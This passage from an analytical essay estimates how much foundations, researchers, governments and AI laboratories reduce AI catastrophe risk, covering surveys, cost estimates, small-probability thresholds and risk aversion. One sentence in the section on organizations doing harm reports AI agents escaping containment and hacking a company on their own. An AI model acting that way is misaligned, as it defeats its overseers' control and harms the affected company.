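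A shared probability would also not be enough to make a field an agent. Suppose every AI safety researcher independently reached the same 20% credence, and all of them knew it. They would have a common attitude in List's sense, which might help them coordinate, but they would still need a way to decide together what to do. If they set up a council with a budget and a voting rule, the council might well be a group agent, but researchers who had never agreed to follow it would not be part of it.

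### What an expert survey measures

The aggregate attitude reported by a survey, the usual way to learn what a field thinks, depends on who summarizes the answers. In 2017, for example, a researcher asked staff at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford to independently draw curves showing their credence that AGI would arrive by each date. A reply to Yudkowsky gives the dates by which eight participants thought AGI had an even chance of arriving: 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079.

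The median of the eight dates is 2034 and their mean is about 2041. Averaging the curves themselves could give another date, because the result would depend on the width of each person's curve as well as its midpoint. There is no more reason to treat one of these dates as the institute's belief than another. If the institute had planned its research around 2034, that would have become its working forecast. Without some such use, 2034 only summarizes the answers of eight people, three of whom chose it. The person who collected the answers thought they had held up well, but a summary can be a good prediction without being anyone's official belief.

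In larger surveys, multiplying the median answers to two questions can give a probability that no respondent would accept. A 2017 paper for Finland's foreign ministry, quoted in the replies to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, describes a 2014 survey of AI experts. The median expert gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, and the survey put the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years of human-level AI at 75%. The product, 37.5%, may not match any expert's probability for both events, because the median expert on the first question may be a different person from the median expert on the second. Multiplying the three program officers' median credences in A and B would mislead in the same way. The Finnish paper also warned about the survey's small sample and about who had chosen to respond.

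The problem of who responds is worse for a field than for an organization. Open Philanthropy could in principle have surveyed every employee, because it knew who they were. A field has no such list, so survey designers have to decide whether to include engineers, philosophers, or only researchers who have published at certain conferences. The choice can change the result. One commenter argued that forecasting websites such as Metaculus had predicted AI progress better than superforecasters because the sites attract an unusual number of people who work in AI or worry about its risks. A different mix of people would have given a different "community forecast", even if no one had changed their opinion.

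The forecasting tournament that won Open Philanthropy's separate award is a useful test of how much to trust an aggregate forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 and compared superforecasters with specialists. Schukraft considered its results a serious challenge to his organization's thinking. A commenter in the later discussion instead concluded from the computing forecasts that the superforecasters, like most of the world, had badly underestimated the progress of AI in the 2020s. The superforecasters had predicted that the most expensive AI training run would cost about $35 million in 2024 and $100 million in 2030, whereas Cotra's 2020 report had predicted $1 billion runs by 2025.

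An organization that had planned its grants around the lower forecast would have had to admit a mistake and change its plans. With a survey, each respondent can learn from the error, and the institute that ran the tournament can improve its methods, but no one is responsible for revising the median. The next survey's median may differ because people have changed their minds or because different people answered.

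Surveys of this sort collect experts' estimates of when AGI will arrive or how likely a catastrophe is. Even if every expert agreed, those estimates wouldn't give the field's chance of preventing a catastrophe. A field has no plan, so anyone estimating its chance has to choose a comparison, such as one between the world as it is and a world in which no one had worked on AI safety. That comparison makes sense, and the difference might be large. But no one can choose between those two worlds, whereas a foundation's board can choose whether to spend its next billion dollars.

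## How large an organization's chance of making a difference is

An organization's chance of making a difference is

D = P₁ − P₀,

where P₁ is the probability of a good outcome with its plan and P₀ the probability without it.

If humanity has a 90.6% chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe with the plan and a 90% chance without it, D is 0.6 percentage points, or 6 in 1,000. A foundation's board learns very little from the 90.6%, because nearly all of that chance exists without the plan. The foundation also can't use its confidence in its own work in place of D. For example, a laboratory may be 95% sure of finishing a research project on time and still think the project has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe.

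To the three cases that Kosonen distinguishes for Shivani's gift, an organization should add a fourth, in which its own work causes the catastrophe.

| | Probability |
|---|---|
| Catastrophe whether or not the organization acts | 9% |
| Catastrophe only if it does nothing | 1% |
| Catastrophe only if it acts | 0.4% |
| No catastrophe either way | 89.6% |

With these invented numbers, the risk is 10% if the organization does nothing and 9.4% if it acts. D is 0.6 percentage points, the 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe minus the 0.4% chance of causing one. An organization that counted only the catastrophes it might prevent would overstate its chance by two-thirds.

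### Adding up the members' contributions

Suppose n people contribute to the plan one after another, and let F(k) be the probability of a good outcome once the first k have contributed. Then

D = F(n) − F(0) = [F(1) − F(0)] + [F(2) − F(1)] + … + [F(n) − F(n−1)].

Every term between F(0) and F(n) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. An organization's chance is therefore the sum of what its members add in turn. The order may change how much each person adds, but not the total.

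A member's marginal chance is a different number, the amount that person would add by joining last. The sum of all n members' marginal chances can be far above or below D, depending on how their contributions combine.

With constant returns, the two totals are equal. If 1,000 people contribute equally and together lower the risk by 1 percentage point, each lowers it by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000, regardless of order.

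When a project needs a minimum amount of money, the donors' marginal chances of making a difference may not add up to D. Suppose a safety project needs a $10 million computer, and donors give $100,000 each. The first 99 gifts aren't enough to buy it, so the 100th adds all of D. If exactly 100 people give, the project would have failed if any one of them hadn't, so their marginal chances add up to 100 times D. If 101 people give, the project would have succeeded without any particular one of them, so their marginal chances add up to zero.

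The asteroid crews are an example of independent tries. If each try succeeds with probability q, all n of them fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ, so

D = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success (q), an organization that makes five million tries has a 99.3% chance of making a difference (D). A try makes a difference only if all the earlier ones have failed, so each try adds slightly less to D than the one before.

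| Tries | Added | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| First million | 63.2% | 63.2% |
| Second million | 23.3% | 86.5% |
| Third million | 8.6% | 95.0% |
| Fourth million | 3.1% | 98.2% |
| Fifth million | 1.2% | 99.3% |

The first try adds one in a million to the chance of success, and the last adds about 7 in a billion. Each crew's try adds only about 7 in a billion, given what the others are doing. These five million contributions add up to 3.4%, although the crews together make success almost certain.

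This result depends heavily on the tries being independent. Suppose they all rely on one untested assumption, which has a 10% chance of being true. Each try has a one-in-a-million chance of success if the assumption is true, and no chance otherwise. D is then 10% of 99.3%, or about 9.9%, and no number of further tries can raise it above 10%. AI safety researchers would face a similar limit if they all assumed that future systems will work much like today's.

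### What funders think a dollar buys

Published estimates use different units, so this section converts them to the cost of lowering a risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* assumes that $1 billion lowers a risk by 1 in 100,000. At that rate, a reduction of 1 in 10,000 costs $10 billion.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) tried to estimate how much good its last dollar would do, meaning the least effective spending it would still want to do. Any grant it makes today should do at least that much good. On the *80,000 Hours* podcast in January 2021, Ajeya Cotra put the estimate at roughly $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each 0.01 percentage point increase in the chance of saving the world. The figure has little to do with AI, because Cotra was describing research to speed up the response to new pathogens, as a reply on the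 discussion page *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* (2021) points out. Open Philanthropy intended the figure to be conservative and thought that work on AI risk was more cost-effective.

A last-dollar figure is also a poor guide to what a whole budget achieves. If the best grants come first, the last dollar does less than the average one. In the table of independent tries, the fifth million dollars adds 1.2 percentage points to the chance of success. Multiplying that by five gives about 6%, but the chance of success with all five million dollars is 99.3%.

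The discussion page asks what funders in effective altruism should be willing to pay for 0.01 points, and its author offers some "very fragile" answers. The author was comfortable with $100 million, would lean toward paying about $300 million if the grant was urgent, leaned weakly against $1 billion, and opposed anything far above $10 billion. The first number was based on a project that people had recently become willing to fund, although they had learned nothing especially important about it in the meantime. The later numbers allowed for the author's possible bias toward that project and for money that might arrive in future. All of these figures are the author's judgments of a reasonable price, and nobody had measured what the money would buy.

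One reply reached a similar range by a method its writer called wrong. The method starts from the expectation that grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk, do 10 to 100 times as much good as grants for global health.

- A global health charity saves a child's life for $4,250.
- Lowering the risk of extinction by 0.01 points saves 800,000 of 8 billion people in expectation.
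- At the global health price, that would cost $3.4 billion. If the fund is 10 to 100 times better, it costs $34 million to $340 million.

The calculation assumes the fund's effectiveness, which is the very thing one would want to find out.

Rough agreement among such numbers is weak evidence that they are right, because people in a small field often repeat one another's guesses. When the author mentioned that a grantmaker had privately given similar figures, a reader asked whether this was the same person who had answered elsewhere on the page. It was a different person. In September 2022 the author added a warning against building too much on the numbers, and by then saw more reasons to think the original figures understated the cost of reducing risk than that they overstated it.

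### What a researcher adds

An individual researcher's impact is usually measured in microdooms, each a one-in-a-million reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* calculates this impact with three models, which it describes as extremely naive.

One model assumes that 350 people now work on AI safety, that the ideal number is 100,000, and that a field of that size would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. If returns diminish so that the reduction grows with the logarithm of the workforce, one more person averts 49 microdooms, which lowers the risk by about 1 in 20,000. A second model assumes constant returns, with the risk falling by 10 percentage points as the field grows from 350 people to 10,000, so each newcomer averts about 10 microdooms. A third model assumes that the 350 people already in the field lower the risk by 10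 percentage points and that a tenth of them account for 90% of that reduction. The average person then averts 286 microdooms, but the median person averts only 31.

The figures of 49 and 286 microdooms differ mostly because the first is the effect of one more person and the second is an average per person. On the logarithmic curve, the first 350 people have already lowered the risk by about 10 percentage points, or some 290 microdooms each. The 351st averts only 49 because the others are already there. The estimate of 49 will go out of date quickly if the field grows, as one commenter on the post expected. On the same curve, a newcomer to a field of 3,500 people would avert about 5 microdooms.

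All three models assume an effect for the whole field, 10 or 20 points, and work out what one person contributes to it. They can't support any claim about the size of that effect, because adding the individual contributions together would only give the assumed figure.

In a reply to *How many EA 2021 USDs*, one writer imagines that all of the hundred or so people then doing research on existential risk vanish, along with their past and future work. The writer would then be at least twice as worried about AI. If the risk from AI is 10% with these researchers and 20% without them, they lower it by 10 percentage points, an average of 1,000 microdooms each. This estimate, which is based on how worried one person would feel, is about 20 times the figure for one more newcomer.

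### What a government could buy

Governments can spend much more than foundations and can do things that no foundation can, such as negotiating treaties. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley propose that the United States fund a set of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the measures to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They think 0.5 points is a better estimate of the reduction.

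To make the lower figure plausible, Shulman and Thornley ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about. They claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 of every 1,000 worlds, and call this a low bar. Imagining these worlds makes the claim easier to grasp but gives no reason to believe it. Comparing the claim with the size of the risk is more helpful. Toby Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war combine to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. The measures would then have to remove about 5% of the decade's risk to lower it by 0.1 percentage points, and 27% to lower it by 0.5. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that this decade may be safer than later ones, and in that case the measures would have to remove a larger share.

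Even the lower figure justifies the spending by the government's usual standards. A cut of 0.1 points saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. Shulman and Thornley value this at $646 billion, using the Department of Transportation's lowest value per life and discounting heavily because the benefit comes later. The argument does not depend on the value of future generations, so a government can accept it without relying on a tiny chance of an enormous benefit.

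The estimate is much less informative about AI, because AI safety and governance receive at most $10 billion of the $319.6 billion itemized budget, about 3%. Most of the money goes to preventing pandemics.

### Why the estimates are hard to compare

| Estimate | Cost of 0.01 points | What the figure concerns |
|---|---|---|
| *The Case for Strong Longtermism* | $10 billion | AI catastrophe within 100 years |
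| Open Philanthropy's last dollar | $20 billion | Faster responses to new pathogens |
| *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* | $100 million to $1 billion | A price worth paying to reduce existential risk |
| Shulman and Thornley | $8 billion to $40 billion | Catastrophes that kill 5 billion people, over ten years |

If the chance of making a difference grows in proportion to spending, a billion dollars buys a 1 in 1,000 chance at the lowest of these prices and a 1 in 400,000 chance at the highest. Condorcet's threshold lies between the two. Every figure in the table depends on someone's judgment about a catastrophe that has never happened.

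Part of the difference comes from what people mean by reducing a risk. Cutting a 20% risk "by 1%" could leave 19.8% or 19%. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* uses the first meaning, a share of the risk, while Shulman and Thornley subtract percentage points.

The value of lowering extinction risk also depends on how high the risk is in later centuries. *High risk, low reward* uses a simple model in which every century of human life has the same value v and the same extinction risk r. Lowering this century's risk from r to r − f is then worth fv/r. The same reduction is worth 100 times as much when the risk is 0.2% per century as when it is 20%, because humanity can expect to survive for many more centuries when the risk is low.

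The same thing happens to an organization's chance of making a difference if the good outcome is long survival. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 10.7% chance of lasting ten centuries. An organization that lowers the first century's risk to 19% raises that chance by only 0.13 percentage points. If each later century has a risk of 0.2%, the same work raises it by 0.98 percentage points. Some people who think today's risk is high expect it to fall sharply once humanity gets through a "time of perils", but *High risk, low reward* argues that this expectation is not well supported.

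### Other funders and rival laboratories

P₀ has to account for what others would do if the organization did nothing. Suppose a foundation pays $10 million for a project that lowers the risk by 0.01 points, and there is an 80% chance that another funder would have paid for it. The project depends on the foundation in only the remaining 20% of cases, which is worth 0.002 points. In the other 80%, the foundation saves the second funder $10 million. If that funder spends the money on something half as good, this adds 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004 points. The foundation's total effect is then 0.006 points, which is less than the full 0.01 but three times what it would be credited with if the freed money were ignored.

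The reply in which the researchers vanish raises similar questions about people. Some researchers would have worked on existential risk without the funding, perhaps in their spare time. Some of the benefit comes from past work that started new subfields, where outsiders now make progress. If another team would have made the same discovery two years later, the organization's contribution is the chance that having it two years sooner prevents a catastrophe.

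An AI laboratory's chance of making a difference depends on what its competitors would do. Shulman and Thornley warn that companies and nations racing to build advanced AI may cut corners. They also describe a winner's curse, in which the developers most likely to release a dangerous system are those who most underestimate the danger. Suppose ten laboratories could each release such a system, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. By the same formula used for independent tries, with a dangerous release counted as a "success", the probability that at least one laboratory releases its system is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%.

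If one laboratory drops out, the probability falls only to 61%. But if it stays and persuades the other nine to halve their error rate, the probability falls to 43%, even though its own error rate hasn't changed. On these invented numbers, a laboratory's influence over its rivals matters far more than whether it takes part. This supports the argument that a careful laboratory should stay in the race, but only if its rivals become more careful. If its presence makes them hurry, the same reasoning counts against staying.

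### Organizations that fail or do harm

An organization also has to survive long enough to carry out its plan. In her July 2022 thesis, Kosonen noted that some individuals could plausibly have a non-negligible effect on existential risk through their donations. Her example was Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX and main funder of the Future Fund, which collapsed later that year.

If a plan pays off only after ten years and the organization has a 5% chance of failing each year, it has a 60% chance of lasting that long. Its chance of making a difference is at most 60% of what it would be if survival were certain. The loss is smaller if each year's grants do some good on their own. A collapse can also damage work that others would have supported, for example if a research group turned down another offer because it was counting on the organization's money. When many projects depend on one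 funder, their outcomes aren't independent, because the funder's collapse can make them all fail.

One organization's failure can make the others more important. A commenter on *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* expected less funding for the field because of the FTX collapse. In the post's logarithmic model, each additional researcher averts more microdooms when the workforce is smaller, so the remaining funders' money would do more good.

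D can also be negative. A laboratory that builds powerful systems to study how to make them safe may bring dangerous systems closer. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, which may encourage companies to release stronger models sooner. 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI* reports that AI agents escaped containment and hacked a company on their own, and describes this as perhaps the most important early warning about AI risk so far. If a developer's own agents do something like this, the harm counts against whatever its safety research achieves.

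A modest error in estimating the risks can determine whether D appears positive or negative. The organization in the first table had an estimated 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.4% chance of causing one. If it had underestimated the second figure by a factor of three, the true value would be 1.2% and D would be −0.2 percentage points. Doubling its budget could then double the harm. Averaging its staff's guesses might not reveal the mistake, because people who thought the work harmful would be less likely to have taken the job.

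### What evidence could test an estimate

Nobody can observe D directly. If no catastrophe happens, the organization may have prevented it or may have made no difference, and nobody can rerun events without the organization to find out. The problem is worst for very small effects. A reader of *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off against a 0.01* asked about paying $100,000 to reduce risk by 0.00001 points, the same price per unit of risk as $100 million for 0.01. The author agreed in principle but didn't know how anyone could robustly estimate such a small effect. The nearest example was a cheap project against asteroids, whose frequency scientists can study.

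A foundation can still test parts of its estimate. Suppose it thinks a research program has a 20% chance of producing a working method, that laboratories would have a 30% chance of adopting that method, and that adoption would have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe. Multiplying these gives a D of 0.06%, or about 1 in 1,700. The foundation can write down the first two predictions for every grant and check them later. If laboratories adopt only 5% of the methods that it gave a 30% chance of adoption, it should lower its estimates for new grants to about a sixth of what they would otherwise be.

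A foundation could estimate how often other funders step in by following the projects that narrowly missed its cutoff and counting how many went ahead anyway. It could also choose among borderline applications by lottery, so that the funded and unfunded projects would be similar on average. The Future Fund's collapse provides a rougher test, because it removed a large funder for reasons unrelated to the quality of its grants. If most of its grantees soon found other money, the fund was easier to replace than its budget suggested.

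Evidence about rivals is harder to get, but after a laboratory adopts a precaution or delays a release, it can compare what its competitors do with what they had planned. It can also record its own accidents and near misses, which are evidence about its chance of causing harm.

For some dangers, smaller disasters also help test the final step. Shulman and Thornley note that a pandemic as bad as COVID-19 happens about once a century, and they argue that their pandemic measures would be worthwhile for that reason alone. Ordinary outbreaks can show whether early detection and faster vaccines work. There is no comparable record for AI catastrophes. Researchers can test whether a safety method works on today's models, but they have to judge whether it would work on a system that could disempower humanity. The 1% in the foundation's calculation is that judgment. Someone who accepted all the other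 evidence but changed the 1% to 10% would get a D ten times larger, and someone who changed it to 0.001% would get a D a thousand times smaller.

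## How an organization should treat a small chance

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* uses figures that give a billion-dollar program a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing an AI catastrophe. A foundation that accepts this estimate still has to decide how much such a small chance should influence its spending. It could ignore the chance, give it less weight out of a dislike of gambling, or treat it like any other probability.

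### Which thresholds matter

If someone ignores probabilities below a certain threshold, using the program's chance of success instead of Shivani's 1 in 10 billion changes their decision only if the threshold lies between the two chances. Condorcet's threshold of 1 in 144,768 does. Someone using Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would ignore both chances, and someone using Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would consider both.

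The reasons behind these thresholds don't apply easily to organizations. Buffon based his on the risk of dying within a day. Someone who ignores that risk every day for a year ignores a 3.6% chance of dying, so a foundation planning a ten-year program can't simply adopt his number. Condorcet's figure is closer to what a foundation needs because it is a difference between two probabilities. Kosonen explains that it is the gap between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, which Condorcet thought would worry no one. But if everyone's risk rose by that much for one day, about 55,000 more of the world's 8 billion people would die, and a public health agency would be right to worry about that.

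Monton takes his figure from coin tossing, treating a run of 50 tails from a fair coin as something that won't happen. Since he thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds, a foundation that followed him would need a procedure for choosing one.

A foundation may still ignore a chance above the threshold if it divides that chance into smaller ones. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that could come in any of 100 years and from any of 10 causes. If it considers each combination of year and cause separately, its chance of making a difference in each is about 1 in a million, and a follower of Condorcet would ignore all 1,000 of them. Kosonen calls this the State Individuation Problem. Grouping all the successes together avoids it, but she finds that choice arbitrary. A less arbitrary method is to group possibilities by how good their outcomes are. Her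 example of two space programs shows how that method can go wrong. The table gives how many billion years humanity would survive. Without either program, it would survive for one billion.

| | Event 1 (3%) | Event 2 (1%) | Event 3 (1%) | Event 4 (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Program 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

Program 1 is at least as good as Program 2 in every event and better in event 2. Suppose a space agency ignores probabilities up to just above 2%. Program 1 has a 2% chance of giving humanity five billion years, so the agency leaves out events 2 and 3 and calculates an expected result of about 1.03 billion years. For Program 2 it leaves out only event 3 and gets about 1.04 billion, so it chooses Program 2, the worse program.

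Kosonen also discusses Tail Discounting, a rule that ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extreme ends. If the worst possible outcome is a catastrophe with a probability of 0.1%, ignoring the bottom 1 in 144,768 leaves nearly all of that 0.1% in the calculation. Lowering the catastrophe's probability by even 1 in 10 billion therefore still counts, so Shivani doesn't need to use the organization's chance of success under this rule.

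### Wanting to be sure of doing some good

An organization that wants to be confident its money did some good can avoid long shots without ignoring any probabilities. People who are risk averse about money prefer a certain $100 to an even chance of $50 or $150. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) call the same attitude toward the good that one does oneself "difference-making risk aversion".

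One of their imaginary donors, Mustafa, has $1,000 and is considering two health charities. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no net good in the long run. Splitting the money lowers the chance that none of it does any net good to perhaps 25%, even though he expects that giving it all to the slightly better charity would do more good. Another donor, Evie, prefers global health to preventing extinction because money spent on the latter will almost certainly achieve next to nothing. Both are averse to the risk that their own contributions achieve little. Someone averse to the risk of the world going badly might, unlike Evie, pay to prevent the worst outcomes, as people do when they buy insurance.

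Greaves and colleagues use a coin toss to show what is wrong with this attitude. The numbers in the next table measure how good the world will be, and x is a small positive amount.

| | Heads | Tails | Difference the agent makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 0 | None |
| A | 20 | 10 | 10 either way |
| B | 10 | 20 + x | 0 if heads, 20 + x if tails |

Option A gives the world an even chance of 10 or 20, and B gives it an even chance of 10 or 20 + x. B is at least as likely as A to reach any given level of goodness and more likely to reach some levels, which is what it means to say that B stochastically dominates A. Anyone who cares only about how good the world is should choose B. But someone who is averse to risk in her own contribution will choose A if x is small enough, because B achieves nothing if the coin lands heads. For example, if she maximizes the expected square root of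 the difference she makes, she will choose A whenever x is below 20. (The paper gives 2.5, apparently a slip.)

A second example involves two donors, Rio and Renzo, who could also be two foundations. Each can fund a safe program, which saves two lives but does a little harm, or a risky one, which has an even chance of saving four lives or none. Exactly one of the two risky programs will succeed. Suppose the harm from each safe program is as bad as losing a tenth of a life. If both donors choose the risky program, they save four lives for certain. If both choose the safe one, they also save four lives but do harm equivalent to losing 0.2 of a life. Each may still choose the safe program, preferring the equivalent of 1.9 lives saved for certain to an even chance of saving four or none. Greaves and colleagues call this collective defeat.

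If Rio and Renzo were program officers at the same foundation, their director could avoid the problem by looking at the foundation's results as a whole. Greaves and colleagues point out that this kind of defeat can't occur within a group whose members care about the risk in what they achieve together. It can still occur between groups. They suspect that anyone who keeps asking why the group shouldn't include more people will end up caring about the world instead of about making a difference. A foundation that worries about its own contribution can therefore avoid the problem among its staff but still face it with other foundations.

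Collective defeat has other causes. Greaves and colleagues describe two agents who care only about how well the world goes but differ in how much risk they will accept. Each chooses sensibly by their own standard, but together they get a result that is certain to be worse than another they could have had. The problem might therefore be poor coordination rather than the desire to make a difference. Poor coordination is harder to blame in the coin example, which involves only one agent.

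Greaves and colleagues conclude only that the attitudes in these examples are not pure benevolence, not that wanting to make a difference is always wrong. A person might want to make a difference in order to have a more meaningful life, but a foundation whose charter commits it to helping others can hardly give that reason. It may have practical reasons for caution, such as the risk that a run of failures will drive donors away. It may also have a better reason than Mustafa to divide its money, since a charity that can use $1,000 well may not be able to use $100 million as effectively.

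Organizations that insist on good evidence can also achieve less together than they could have. In another of the paper's examples, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and a second holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. One donor must bet on black and another on red, and each chooses which urn to bet on. A winning bet on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a winning bet on the second saves slightly more, say 10.5. If both donors bet on the second urn, exactly one of them wins, so they save 10.5 lives for certain. If both insist on known odds, they bet on the first urn and save only 10.

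### One rescue or a hundred

Risk aversion is easier to defend when someone faces a choice only once. Johanna Thoma's *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* (2022) gives the example of a rescue center that can send a team to one of two accidents. The team would certainly save one person at the first, and would have an even chance of saving three people or nobody at the second. Going to the second would save more people on average, 1.5 rather than 1, but Thoma thinks many people would choose the first and that this would be neither irrational nor immoral.

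Now suppose someone has to make 100 such choices at once, and the accidents are independent. Always taking the certain rescue now looks unreasonable, because it saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average and has only about a 0.04% chance of saving fewer than 100.

Thoma writes about machines that make decisions for people, such as self-driving cars. Such a machine could act for its user, who might face a dangerous choice once in a lifetime, or for a designer or regulator, who settles thousands of such choices together. She uses the term "moral proxy problem" for the question of whom the machine should act for. The user's preference for caution is consistent with the regulator's preference for the gamble, because they are different agents with different decisions to make. Coordinating with other users would not help the user, since her own odds stay the same however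 many other machines take the gamble.

A foundation is much like the regulator, and a program officer who will recommend only a few large grants in her career is more like the user. Thoma thinks it can be unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only from the higher level. By the same reasoning, a foundation that asks its officers to accept long odds should judge them on how well they estimated the odds, not on whether a particular grant succeeded.

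The smaller a gamble's average advantage, the more times it must be repeated before it reliably beats the cautious option. Thoma also considers a version in which the team has only a 34% chance of saving three people, so the gamble saves 1.02 people on average. Over 100 accidents, the gambling policy would save fewer people than the cautious one about 46% of the time. That chance would fall below 1% only after roughly 27,000 accidents.

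### Hits-based giving and the long run

Some foundations deliberately make grants that will probably fail. In a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy, Holden Karnofsky wrote that the organization was open to funding work with a more than 90% chance of failure. He compared philanthropy to venture capital, in which a few enormous successes make up for many losses. One of his examples was the Rockefeller Foundation's investment in agricultural research, which helped start the Green Revolution and, by a common estimate, saved over a billion people from starvation. He acknowledged that examples like this might mislead, because people forget the failures.

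Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving*, the current version of the policy, compares two imaginary grants of $1 million. One would certainly prevent 500 deaths, while the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Coefficient Giving considers them equally promising and has no inherent preference for high or low risk. But it suspects that its estimates are more often too high than too low, which can be a practical reason to choose the safer grant. If the risky grant's true chance of success were 5%, it would prevent only 250 deaths in expectation.

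Both accounts are based on expected value and the results of a whole portfolio. Neither requires the organization to last a long time, but the policy is easier to accept if it does. A foundation that makes one such risky grant will probably achieve nothing with it. If it makes 50 independent ones, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.5%.

This is one form of the long-run argument for maximizing expected value. Over many independent bets, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected value, so maximizing expected value is very likely to turn out best. The smaller the chance of success, the more bets the argument requires.

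| Chance of success per bet | Independent bets needed for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | About 300,000 |
| 1 in 10 billion | About 30 billion |

A large foundation can make 29 grants in a year, but it can't fund 300,000 programs at $1 billion each. Those would cost $300 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. So when the chance of success is 1 in 100,000, an organization, like a person, can't expect to make enough attempts for one to succeed.

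Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues from cases like Pascal's mugging that people who maximize expected value can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". Kosonen describes a case in which repeating the bet doesn't help. Every fifty years, Satan offers to toss a coin for Pascal or his descendants. Tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth, and heads brings an unimaginable number of happy planets. The prize is so large that accepting always has the higher expected value, but the coin is so biased that it will almost certainly never land heads, even in 20 million tosses. Pascal accepts, and humanity almost certainly faces a billion years of torture. Maximizing expected value is overwhelmingly likely to turn out worse than refusing, so appealing to long-run results counts against it in this case. No organization will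 last a billion years, and even that would allow too few tosses to make a win likely.

People who ignore small probabilities could evaluate an organization's programs together over its long life. Kosonen reports that Monton and Nicholas Smith, who both defend ignoring small chances, think a person should evaluate similar choices made at different times together, and should not ignore a small chance if the combined chance is above the threshold. Suppose a foundation ignores chances below 1 in 100,000 and plans 20 programs, each of which lowers the risk of catastrophe by 1 in a million. Together they lower it by 1 in 50,000, so the foundation begins. After 11 programs, the remaining nine would lower the risk by less than 1 in 100,000, so it stops. If it foresees this, it should treat the plan as having 11 programs, but then the same reasoning would make it stop after two. The combined effect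 of two programs is below the threshold, so it never begins.

The method therefore works only for an agent that can commit to a plan in advance and keep to it. A foundation with an endowment and a binding charter may be able to do so, but one that relies on a single funder's continuing interest probably can't.

### Bets that fail together and losses that last

Making many bets reduces risk less when the bets tend to succeed or fail together. For Coefficient Giving's risky grant, the standard deviation (a measure of how far results typically spread around the average) is 1,500 deaths prevented. If a foundation makes n such grants and every pair has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the average result per grant is

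1,500 × √(r + (1 − r)/n).

With 100 independent grants, the correlation r is zero and the spread falls to 150. If r is 0.2, the spread falls only to about 684, and adding more grants cannot bring it below about 671. Grants in the same field are often somewhat correlated because they depend on the same theory, the same few experts or the same political conditions.

Even independent grants don't average out if they are all meant to prevent a single event. A foundation that makes 100 health grants can save a few lives or many, and the total is likely to be near the expected number. A foundation that makes 100 grants to prevent one catastrophe will either prevent it or change nothing. If each grant lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, all 100 lower it by 0.1 points, and there is a 99.9% chance that they change nothing. The foundation's chance of preventing the catastrophe is 100 times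 that of a single grant, but it is still only 1 in 1,000. The foundation could act on that chance because it accepts expected value as a guide, but it can't expect its successes to make up for its failures.

The comparison with venture capital is also misleading about losses. The Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *High-risk high-reward philanthropy* includes the objection that shares in a limited company rarely have negative value for their owners, however much harm the company does. But a grant can have a large negative value for a foundation that cares about the world, for example if it pays for a dangerous virology experiment or intensifies competition among AI laboratories.

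Coefficient Giving tries to fund only projects whose worst plausible outcome is acceptable. This precaution matters more as the number of projects grows. An organization that takes 200 independent gambles, each with a 0.5% chance of an irreversible disaster, has a 63% chance of causing at least one. If the disaster ends civilization, no later success can compensate for it. An organization that will take many such gambles therefore has more reason to change its policy than a person who will take only one. The organization can still use expected value, provided that it counts everything a disaster would prevent people from doing afterward.

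### Where the collective ends

If an organization's chance is below the threshold, it might add other organizations' chances to its own, as Collective Difference-Making suggests. Kosonen raises several problems with this approach.

The organization would have to decide whose chances to include. Kosonen asks whether small children, animals, intelligent aliens or AI systems would count. One answer is to include only those engaged in the same undertaking, and another is to include those similar enough that one's own choice is evidence about theirs. Including only the organization's own members would be simpler, but any boundary can create an each-we dilemma between the people inside it and the people outside. Suppose ten foundations each have an independent 1 in 500,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and each ignores chances below 1 in 100,000. None of them acts, even though together they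 would have about a 1 in 50,000 chance of preventing it.

In a larger-scale example from Kosonen, asteroids are heading toward many planets, and each planet has one defense system with a tiny chance of stopping its own asteroid. If the people on each planet consider only their own planet, nobody fires and every planet is lost. If they all fire, at least one planet will probably survive.

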